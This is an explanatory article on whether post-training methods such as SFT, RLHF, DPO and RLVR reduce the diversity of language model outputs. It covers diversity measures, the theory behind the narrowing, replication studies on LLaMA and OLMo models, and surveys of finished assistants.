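# Does post-training always reduce the diversity of language model outputs?

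## What does the claim of diversity loss say, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that, given a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. A sampling routine draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Because each draw is random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. The diversity of a model's outputs is how much those answers differ. Since the early 2020s, researchers have reported that diversity shrinks when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Such a loss matters to anyone who wants several stories, several attempts at a hard problem, or a fair spread of opinion from one model.

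Temperature and top-p control how a model samples each token. Temperature, written t, raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "rose" a probability of 0.8 and "tulip" 0.2, those probabilities stay the same at t = 1. The probability of "rose" increases to 0.94 at t = 0.5, falls to 0.67 at t = 2, and approaches 1 as t approaches zero. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.9, and discards the rest. A typical diversity experiment fixes both settings, sends one prompt to the model K times, and compares the K answers.

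### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may write "Lima" or add four more quiz questions, because both continuations occur on web pages. Post-training, meaning all later tuning, turns it into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts paired with example answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to make those answers more probable.

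The next stage is preference tuning, in which raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Recent pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests.

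Olmo 3 is a family of models that went through the whole sequence, and its developers publish the checkpoint from every stage. Researchers can therefore study each stage separately, which they cannot do with a commercial assistant whose base model is private. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the recipe for the reasoning version: SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

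### The claim and its look-alikes

The claim is that a tuned model's answers to the same prompt are more alike than those of the model it was tuned from. For example, a base model asked forty times to name a flower might name a dozen kinds, while the assistant built on it might answer "rose" thirty-five times.

Words such as "homogenization" also refer to three other claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that different models produce similar outputs. If assistants from five companies all name roses most often when asked for a flower, a user gains little by switching. But the similarity between models doesn't show how varied each model's outputs are. Five models could share the same broad distribution of flowers, or each could nearly always name one flower that the others rarely name.

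Another claim is that models vary less than people do. The homogenization gap is how much more similar a model's answers to a prompt are to one another than different people's answers are. Measuring the gap only in an assistant doesn't show whether post-training caused it, since the base model may have had it already.

Finally, people who write with models may become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found this, one by Padmakumar and He on co-writing and one by Anderson and colleagues on brainstorming with ChatGPT. The results of such studies depend on both how varied a model's suggestions are and how people use them.

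Even for a single model, "more alike" has two readings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, wrote both down. For any measure D that scores a set of texts, with K answers to each of N prompts:

per-input diversity = (1/N) · Σ D(the K answers to prompt i)

across-input diversity = D(one answer from each of the N prompts)

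The claim of diversity loss normally refers to per-input diversity, which is how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. Across-input diversity is how much its replies vary from one prompt to another. A model that always gave the same apt reply to a given prompt, but a different one for each prompt, would have no per-input diversity and high across-input diversity. Opening every reply with the same paragraph would reduce a model's across-input diversity.

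### Measures of wording and of meaning

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers, U, by the total number, T. This ratio punishes length, because any long text starts to repeat its words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) therefore divide U by the number of different n-grams that T random draws from a vocabulary of V items would produce:

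EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

With a toy vocabulary of ten words, a ten-word text with five different words has a plain ratio of 0.50 and an EAD of 0.77. A twenty-word text with seven different words has a lower plain ratio, 0.35, but an EAD of 0.80. The correction is much weaker at realistic sizes. Karouzos and colleagues take V, the vocabulary size, from the model's tokenizer. If V is 100,000 and sixteen answers have 200 tokens each, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 3,149 out of 3,200, so the adjustment changes the score by less than 2%. Real prose repeats "the" and "of" far sooner than random draws would, so EAD probably still penalizes longer texts to some extent.

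Semantic measures start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Semantic diversity is usually the mean cosine distance over all pairs of answers:

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

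The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species in a habitat is the exponential of an entropy. One arranges the pairwise similarities in a K × K table, divides by K, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are never negative and add up to one. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

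The measure runs from 1, when all K answers are identical, to K, when they are all fully dissimilar, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures.

Four openings for a story show how far the two families can part:

- An old keeper climbed the lighthouse stairs at dusk.
- Evening fell while the elderly watchman mounted his tower.
- Night neared, and Grandfather trudged up to the lamp.
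- Sunset faded; a grey-haired man ascended toward the beacon.

The four texts contain 36 words in total. Only "the" recurs, so 33 are different and distinct-1 is 33/36 = 0.92. All 32 two-word sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 1. EAD for single words, with a vocabulary of normal size, is also 0.92. The set is varied by all three lexical measures, yet all four texts describe an old man climbing a lighthouse at nightfall. Suppose an encoder gives every pair a cosine of 0.8 (a figure invented for easy arithmetic). The mean cosine distance is then 0.2. The eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which give a Vendi Score of 1.8 out of a possible 4.

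Now take "The baker opened the door and found a wolf", and swap the baker and the wolf for a widow and a letter, a boy and a staircase, a judge and a coffin. The wording barely changes while the story does. With an equally invented cosine of 0.5 for every pair, the ranking turns over:

| Set of four openings | Distinct-1 | Mean cosine distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
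| Door | 0.39 | 0.50 | 2.9 |

Agreement between the last two columns adds little evidence because both are calculated from the same cosine similarities. Karouzos and colleagues note that the Vendi Score makes their own results easier to read by expressing diversity as a number of distinct answers, but does not independently confirm them.

Another measure, NLI diversity, is based on whether the answers are logically compatible. A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier estimates the probabilities that one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, s is the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, averaged over both orders. NLI diversity is 1 minus the mean of s over all pairs. Take "The keeper lived alone" and "Nobody shared the keeper's tower". If the classifier puts entailment at 0.9 and contradiction at 0 in both directions, the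 pair's diversity is 0.1. If the second sentence is instead "The keeper's wife lived there too", with contradiction at 0.9 and entailment at 0, the diversity is 1.9. Unrelated sentences give about 1. High values are hard to interpret, though. When Karouzos and colleagues found contradictions among a tuned model's answers on contested topics, they could not determine whether the model was expressing several stances or was incoherent.

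All these measures work on finished texts. The branching factor works on the probabilities behind them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's whole answer (its total uncertainty, in natural-log units) and N is the number of tokens. If the model faces two equally likely tokens at every step, B is 2. If one token has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1 throughout, B is 1.38. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Yang and colleagues estimate B from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers they compute the entropy at each step. For long ones they substitute the average negative log-probability of the sampled text, which approaches the same value as the text grows.

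A model can have a low branching factor and still give many different answers. If its first token picks one of sixteen equally likely plots and fully determines the next 99 tokens, its branching factor is only 1.03, but it can produce sixteen different stories. A model can also have a high branching factor when its outputs all mean the same thing, for example if it chooses between "big" and "large" at every turn. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats diversity of token predictions and diversity of generated outputs as separate quantities, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

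### Why theory predicts narrowing

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when SFT uses one target answer for each training prompt, an unconstrained model minimises its loss by giving that answer with probability one. Real models stop well short of this and have to handle prompts outside the training set, so the diversity of their outputs depends heavily on how varied the example answers are.

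RLHF pays the model for reward and charges it for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(tuned, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio between the tuned and the reference model's probabilities, taken over the tuned model's own answers. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. (Some writers, Dierking and colleagues among them, use the inverse, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The best possible policy has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO, so it is DPO's target as well:

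p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here q(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. When one compares two answers, Z cancels:

p(y₁) / p(y₂) = (q(y₁) / q(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

The tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give an example with two answers, in which the reference model produces each half the time and 80% of raters prefer y₁. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about such judgements, the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds: ln(80/20) = 1.386. With β = 0.1, the tuned model's odds are 4 to the tenth power, about 1.05 million to one, so it gives y₁ with probability 99.9999%.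 At the same β, a 55–45 split among raters becomes 88–12. Slocum and colleagues put customary values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, but the tuned model would keep the raters' 80–20 split only at β = 1.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, while Rafailov and colleagues credit the term with preserving diversity. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to reward maximization, which the penalty counteracts. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a higher β always pulls the optimum back toward the reference model. Slocum and colleagues object to using one coefficient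 to set both how spread out the tuned model's outputs are and how closely it follows the reference, and they propose a separate coefficient for each.

RLVR is a special case because many correct answers earn exactly the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula then keeps the odds between those answers the same as in the reference model. A rare correct method stays rare relative to a common one, however weak the KL penalty is. The Olmo 3 recipe has no KL penalty in its RLVR stage, so every distribution over correct answers scores equally well on the objective, and the details of training determine which one the model learns.

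Tuning can also broaden a model's outputs. Suppose a reference model gives one poor answer 90% of the time and each of ten good answers 1% of the time. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the poor answer nearly disappears and the good ones rise to about 10% each. The effective number of answers (again the exponential of the entropy) rises from 1.7 to 10. Tuning narrows the outputs when the reference model is broad and the rewards are uneven, and experiments are needed to show whether real models and prompts are like that.

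### Choices on which studies differ

Those experiments differ in ways that can change the answer, and the choice of models and training stages to compare matters most. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF models with SFT models, so they could not detect any loss of diversity that SFT had already caused. Yang and colleagues compared Llama base models with the finished assistants, and Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 stage by stage from its base model. Other studies use people's answers as the reference distribution, against which they judge a model's variety.

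The models being compared rarely receive identical prompts, even when the question is the same. For example, Yang and colleagues wrapped the tuned models' prompts in the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from the assistant's. The task also matters, because an arithmetic problem has one right answer while a story prompt doesn't.

Temperature and the number of samples per prompt, K, vary between studies. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0 and a lower temperature makes a base model more predictable too. Both studies drew 16 samples per prompt, while Yang and colleagues drew 50. Mean cosine distance does not depend on K, on average, but the Vendi Score and distinct-n do. The maximum Vendi Score is K, and distinct-n falls as text accumulates, so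 scores on either metric are comparable only when K is the same.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as in the lighthouse and door example. Filtering for quality can also change the result, because without a filter, a model that gives six sensible answers and ten different nonsensical ones can score as highly diverse. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed cosine distance twice, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones. Effective semantic diversity extends this idea by counting only, or mainly, answers of acceptable quality.

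## Has the original result been reproduced?

Most later studies of diversity loss respond to Kirk and colleagues' 2023 comparison of SFT and RLHF models. Two earlier papers had reported a loss under RLHF, but in narrow settings and only with self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the outputs share. Later studies have also found losses in newer models, but they usually changed the models, the tuning method and the measure all at once. They are therefore stronger evidence for the general claim than for the original numbers.

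### The summarisation experiment

Kirk and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which hired annotators had marked the better one. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 to train the fine-tuned model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

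To measure diversity, they had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording (EAD) and in meaning (embedding distance). The two models did not differ meaningfully in NLI diversity. The paper shows the LLaMA scores only in a bar chart without printed values, so later studies have no exact figures to match.

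The loss of diversity was much smaller across inputs. When Kirk and colleagues took one summary of each post and compared the summaries of different posts, the SFT model scored only slightly higher than the RLHF model. On their charts, the across-input scores lie between roughly 0.80 and 0.90 for EAD and between 0.70 and 0.80 for embedding distance, so the models are at most about 0.1 apart on either. One would expect a small gap, because a summary of a post about a sick dog has to differ from one about a tax bill, however uniform the model's style.

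Some loss of diversity remained, which suggests that RLHF gave summaries of unrelated posts a common style. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model alone could explain the loss. They drew sixteen summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. On EAD and embedding distance, the selected summaries were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's usual summaries, or more so. Selecting for reward therefore didn't make the summaries more alike, which suggests that the reinforcement learning itself caused the loss.

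The team repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of base models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They report the same pattern across sizes, with a large loss of diversity among outputs for the same input and a small loss across different inputs. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one base model, although the same team ran all the tests with posts and ratings from the same collection.

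In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, by contrast, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that the measures were unsuitable, because other researchers had designed them for outputs of about a sentence. They also noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores. The models may also have affected the result. They came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of models and data for studying RLHF, whose SFT model was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so the SFT model's outputs may already have been less diverse, leaving less diversity for further RLHF to reduce.

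Another result conflicts with the theory, which predicts that a higher KL coefficient keeps the tuned model closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and found that higher values gave less per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. The theory describes an optimum that training may never reach, but Kirk and colleagues did not explain the result.

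### The dispute over OpenAI's models

Before this experiment, people already suspected that RLHF narrows outputs. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates its probability on very few outputs. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci spread its probability more widely. Janus linked this behaviour to RLHF, and many readers accepted the link. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not RLHF.

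*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, revisited the question after OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, unlike text-davinci-002. The post compared both models with their base model, code-davinci-002, by asking each for a random number and measuring the entropy of the next token. It used two prompts from janus and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across the four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models.

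The post also re-examined a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 had kept ending with a character leaving. The author sampled ten continuations from davinci. Someone left in six, and three of the others fell into endless repetition. This shows that an untuned model can favour one ending too, although the low sampling temperature of 0.3 may have contributed. Commenters pointed out that davinci was not the base model of the two tuned models. After switching to code-davinci-002 for the number prompts, the author no longer found a case where the base model had by far the lowest entropy.

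Four prompts are enough to refute the claim that RLHF collapses every output distribution, but they provide little evidence about how often it does. If RLHF narrowed the answers to a quarter of all prompts, a random sample of four would include none of those prompts about 32% of the time. These four weren't a random sample either, since all of them were requests for a number. OpenAI had also published too little about its training to attribute a difference between the models to a single step. The author acknowledged most of these limitations and added that the GPT-4 technical report, published after the post, showed an RLHF model with less spread in its probabilities.

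A commenter made a more basic objection, that next-token entropy can miss the kind of sameness users complain about. A model whose stories all end in a wedding party can still have high entropy. The commenter had generated a lot of poetry with these models and ranked davinci as the most varied and text-davinci-003 as the least, the opposite of what the post's title might suggest. The author replied that the post was not meant to call the mode collapse findings wrong. An attempt to compare completions by their embeddings had failed because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

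Both sides of the forum dispute could be right, since text-davinci-003 could have spread its probability over many numbers and still written much the same poem each time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* allows for this by distinguishing token predictions from finished outputs. The study measured a series of models after each tuning step in a controlled set-up and found that the steps differ in their effects, so it is too simple to treat the loss of diversity as a single effect and blame one step for it.

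### Preferences without collapse

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) report what looks like a counterexample in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used preferences during pretraining instead of tuning a finished base model. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens to avoid toxic language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. Automatic scorers, such as a toxicity classifier, provided the preferences, not human raters.

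Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining. Filtering dropped low-scoring documents. Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, then asked for "good" text at generation time. The other three methods changed how strongly the model learned from each passage, according to its score. For the toxicity and personal-information models, they calculated the entropy of word frequencies over 2,048 samples. Conditional training lowered the entropy, and filtering lowered it less. The other three methods roughly matched ordinary pretraining but produced slightly more repetition within each text. None of the five caused a significant collapse in entropy.

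This is weak evidence against Kirk and colleagues, because the models mostly wrote without a prompt, and such samples can't show how much several answers to one question differ. Word frequencies are also a poor way to tell whether texts share a theme or a plot. The preference also excluded very little, since conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.014 in the ordinary model's samples to 0.001. A model can stop producing that small share of its text and keep nearly all of its variety, whereas a reward model for summaries ranks every possible summary above or below others. The experiment does show that training on preferences need not cause collapse when the preference excludes little and the method doesn't try to maximize a score.

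### A pre-registered test on OLMo 2

The closest recent replication is *I've Seen How This Goes*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng. They pre-registered their main comparisons, predicting that diversity would fall from the base model to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and over the whole pipeline.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B, a model from the generation before Olmo 3. As with Olmo 3, its developers published a checkpoint for each stage. The prompts were 200 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm evaluation set, now part of the AlpacaEval benchmark, and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which measures how varied a model's answers are. At each stage, they sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, with a limit of 100 tokens per answer.

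They also introduced a new measure, which they call progressive conditional surprise. The idea is that if answers are alike, reading some of them makes the next one easier to predict. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the prompt followed by the ten answers in a row. Its probabilities give the surprise of each answer in bits per byte. (A token with probability one half costs one bit, and a byte is about one English letter.) After averaging over 25 random orderings, the score is

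D = C · aₙ, with C = 2^(−h)

Here aₙ is the surprise of the last answer given the prompt and the other nine answers, and h is the average surprise of the answers when the model processes each one alone. The factor C lowers the score of gibberish, which stays surprising no matter how much of it the model has processed.

In tests on artificial sets, surprise fell from 0.80 bits per byte for the first of ten paraphrases of one text to 0.16 for the tenth. For ten texts in several formats, such as recipes, poems and code, it fell only from 0.78 to 0.31. C was close to 0.6 for both sets, so the paraphrases scored 0.09 and the mixed formats 0.19. For random characters, surprise was still 6.68 bits per byte at the end, but a C of 0.007 reduced their score to 0.05.

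Surprise per byte depends on the length of a text, so Khoriaty and colleagues matched lengths before scoring. For each prompt they cut all 40 answers, ten from each of the four stages, to the length of the shortest. They dropped a prompt if this left fewer than 50 bytes, or about nine words, which left 150 AlpacaEval prompts and 39 from NoveltyBench. Diversity fell at every stage on both:

| Stage | AlpacaEval: mean D | Effect size of fall from previous stage | NoveltyBench: mean D | Effect size of fall from previous stage |
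|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | – | 0.481 | – |
| SFT | 0.329 | 1.62 | 0.369 | 1.21 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.312 | 0.96 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.23 | 0.303 | 0.38 |

The effect size is the average fall per prompt divided by the standard deviation of those falls. If the falls follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 1.62 means about 95% of prompts lost diversity, and 0.68 means about 75%. For the whole pipeline, the effect sizes are 2.43 and 1.89, and the mean score drops by about 42% and 37%. Khoriaty and colleagues report that all three predicted falls were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. They made no prediction about the small step from DPO to RLVR.

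Cutting the answers could have exaggerated the loss of diversity, because assistants often open with stock phrases. But the same fall appeared on all 300 prompts with the answers uncut. EAD and embedding distance also agreed with the new score, showing a loss on OLMo 2's length-matched answers to instruction-following prompts. Kirk and colleagues had seen no difference in instruction following with either measure.

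The new score can fall when individual answers become more predictable, even if they don't become more alike. Suppose ten answers have nothing in common, so reading nine of them doesn't help predict the tenth. They would score 0.9 × 2^(−0.9) = 0.48 at 0.9 bits per byte, but only 0.30 at 0.4 bits per byte. That drop is nearly as large as OLMo 2's, even though the answers differ as much as before. Embedding distance doesn't have this problem, so its agreement with the new score is reassuring. Embedding distance was also more accurate in a test on sets of texts that people had written to be either varied or repetitive. It sorted 90% of them correctly, while the new score sorted 85% at best.

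The fall from base to SFT could be partly a loss of incoherent answers. This fall makes up 76% of the total on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench. In the artificial tests with Qwen2.5-3B, a mixture of coherent and incoherent texts scored 0.41, more than twice the score of the coherent texts in several formats. The OLMo 2 base model may well have produced such a mixture, because it received each instruction as raw text, without a chat template. EAD and embedding distance can't show whether it did, since incoherent text raises both.

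This doubt applies less to the drop from SFT to DPO, because both models had learned to follow instructions. That drop is also the closest equivalent to the original comparison of SFT with RLHF. It was 13% of the SFT score on AlpacaEval and 15% on NoveltyBench. If most of the loss in OLMo 2 is real, Kirk and colleagues would have missed most of it in this model, because they started measuring after SFT.

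### How close and how independent the repeats are

An exact reproduction would require retraining LLaMA 7B on the same Reddit data, or at least rescoring the original summaries. Kirk and colleagues released their code, but Khoriaty and colleagues note that the generated summaries were never made public, so rescoring them was not possible. Khoriaty and colleagues have published all 12,000 answers from their own study, so others can check the OLMo 2 result with any measure.

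*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stays closer to the original design. It compares SFT and RLHF models on the same Reddit summarisation task and includes EAD among its measures, but uses newer base models (Gemma with two and seven billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with one and three billion). It mainly tests whether an extra reward for novelty can remedy the loss of diversity under ordinary RLHF. This reward raised diversity by 6% to 18% over ordinary RLHF, depending on the model. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, it also produced more varied wording than SFT. So reinforcement learning from preferences need not cause the loss seen under ordinary RLHF.

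The OLMo 2 study is a conceptual replication. It tests the same idea with DPO and RLVR in place of RLHF, on different tasks and with a different main measure. Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 and Yang and colleagues' work on Llama are also conceptual replications. A conceptual replication can show that a finding holds more widely, but if it fails, one can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the changes caused the different result.

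Most of the contrary results are ambiguous in that way. The forum post reports measurements of single tokens, and Korbak and colleagues studied pretraining. Kirk and colleagues' null result on instruction following is closer to the main experiment, but they doubted that their measures suited that task. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) poses a different challenge by counting only outputs of acceptable quality when measuring diversity.

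The supporting studies are also not fully independent of one another. The Allen Institute for AI built both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so a quirk of its training recipes could affect every study of either family. Kirk and colleagues and the curiosity-driven study share a summarisation task, and the AlpacaFarm project supplied models for one study and prompts for another. Reusing public checkpoints makes it easier to test new measures but adds no new training runs. The extremely small p-values for OLMo 2, down to about 10⁻²⁶, show that the fall holds over many prompts for one set of checkpoints, but they don't measure how much it would vary if the developers trained the model again with a different random seed or different example answers.

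## Does the loss appear in every model family, size and generation?

Most of the replications used models from Meta or the Allen Institute for AI, so the loss could still be specific to a few training recipes. Evidence on a wider range of models comes from before-and-after comparisons and surveys of finished assistants. The comparisons score a base model and the assistant built on it, so they need a public base model. The surveys can include closed models such as Claude and Gemini, but they can't isolate the effect of tuning.

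### Open models before and after tuning

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) scored base and tuned models from three developers on the same prompts. It used a measure from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) that counts how many of ten answers to a prompt are different. Two answers count as the same if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other, so a story retold with new character names is not a new answer. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. An answer that matches none starts a new group, and the final number of groups is the score.

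Samuel and colleagues used the benchmark's 100 hand-written prompts, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital. The table lists their results for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 alongside those of other before-and-after studies. The rows that combine Llama 2 and 3.1 come from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, which compares Meta's base models with Meta's assistants and with Tulu, the Allen Institute's tuned versions. Those rows give Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative d means less diversity after tuning.

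| Models | Stages compared | Task and measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | Base to assistant | Open-ended prompts, distinct answers out of 10 | 8.78 to 2.56 (−71%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Base to assistant | Open-ended prompts, distinct answers out of 10 | 8.79 to 5.16 (−41%) |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Base to assistant | Open-ended prompts, distinct answers out of 10 | 8.17 to 5.57 (−32%) |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Base to RLVR | Instructions, progressive conditional surprise | 0.481 to 0.281 (−42%) |
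| Llama 2 and 3.1, 7B to 70B | Base to all tuned versions | Stories, dissimilarity rated by a judge model | d = −3.60 |
| Llama 2 and 3.1, 7B to 70B | Base to all tuned versions | Stories, EAD | d = +1.65 |
| Llama 2 and 3.1, 7B to 70B | Base to all tuned versions | Programs, embedding distance | d = −1.53 |
| LLaMA, 7B | SFT to RLHF | Summaries, EAD and embedding distance | Large fall, values not printed |
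| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | SFT to RLHF | Summaries, EAD and embedding distance | Fall across sizes |

Every model family here loses variety in meaning after post-training, as long as the measure ignores quality. The effect on wording is less consistent, since the tuned Llama models told more similar stories in more varied words.

Model families differ a lot in how much diversity they lose. The three base models Samuel and colleagues tested score within about 0.6 of one another, but the tuned Qwen model scores less than half as high as either of the other two tuned models. The 95% intervals for the tuned Llama and Olmo models overlap, so their order is uncertain. When Samuel and colleagues asked the tuned Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game set underground, all ten answers were translucent child spirits, with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer.

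The base models' scores probably overstate their useful variety, because base models often ignore the request. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as length limits, the base models pass 9% to 35% of prompts, compared with 74% to 82% for the assistants.

An assistant can recover some of its lost diversity without getting much worse at following instructions. Samuel and colleagues then retrained each assistant with DPO, using pairs of answers with similar reward scores in which the preferred answer was the less redundant one. Qwen3-4B rose from 2.56 to 6.00 distinct answers, closing 55% of the gap with its base model, and its IFEval score hardly changed (81.7% before, 81.2% after). Its conversation-quality score on another benchmark fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. Llama and Olmo both reached about 7.4 distinct answers, though Llama lost six points on IFEval.

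For Gemma, the curiosity-driven study covers only the step from SFT to RLHF. The figures for Mistral below come from finished assistants only.

### Surveys of finished assistants

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 assistants on the hand-written prompts plus 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. The average number of distinct answers ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. All nine closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored below 3.

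*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Like the other survey, it took its 100 prompts from WildChat. Each model wrote 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The mean cosine similarity of the 50 answers' embeddings exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases for the 25 main models, and in about 70% for the full set, which includes many small models.

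Models differ widely here too. Mean embedding similarity exceeded 0.8 on 92% of prompts for Qwen-Max, 89% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 81% for Llama 3.1 405B, 68% for the 13B version of OLMo 2 and 56% for Cohere's Command R+. The two surveys don't always rank models alike. Command R+ looks much more varied than GPT-4o by embedding similarity, but Zhang and colleagues counted slightly fewer distinct answers for Command R+ (2.79) than for GPT-4o (2.88). Neither survey's ranking should therefore be treated as a fixed property of the models.

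A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret, partly because some prompts allow few reasonable answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each prompt allowed, 19% of the ratings were "fewer than 3" and 35% were "more than 20". Across 42 models, though, mean similarity was only slightly lower on prompts that at least one rater said allowed more than 20 answers (0.800) than on the rest (0.837).

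Answers to one prompt also share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity whatever ideas they express. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat some ideas, but less than the raw figure suggests.

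Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from the 43 models. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, and many rarer images made up the rest. The answers were therefore heavily concentrated on one image, not split into two clusters as *Artificial Hivemind* had described. However, time was an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics they tried on newer models, it gave the least varied answers within each model.

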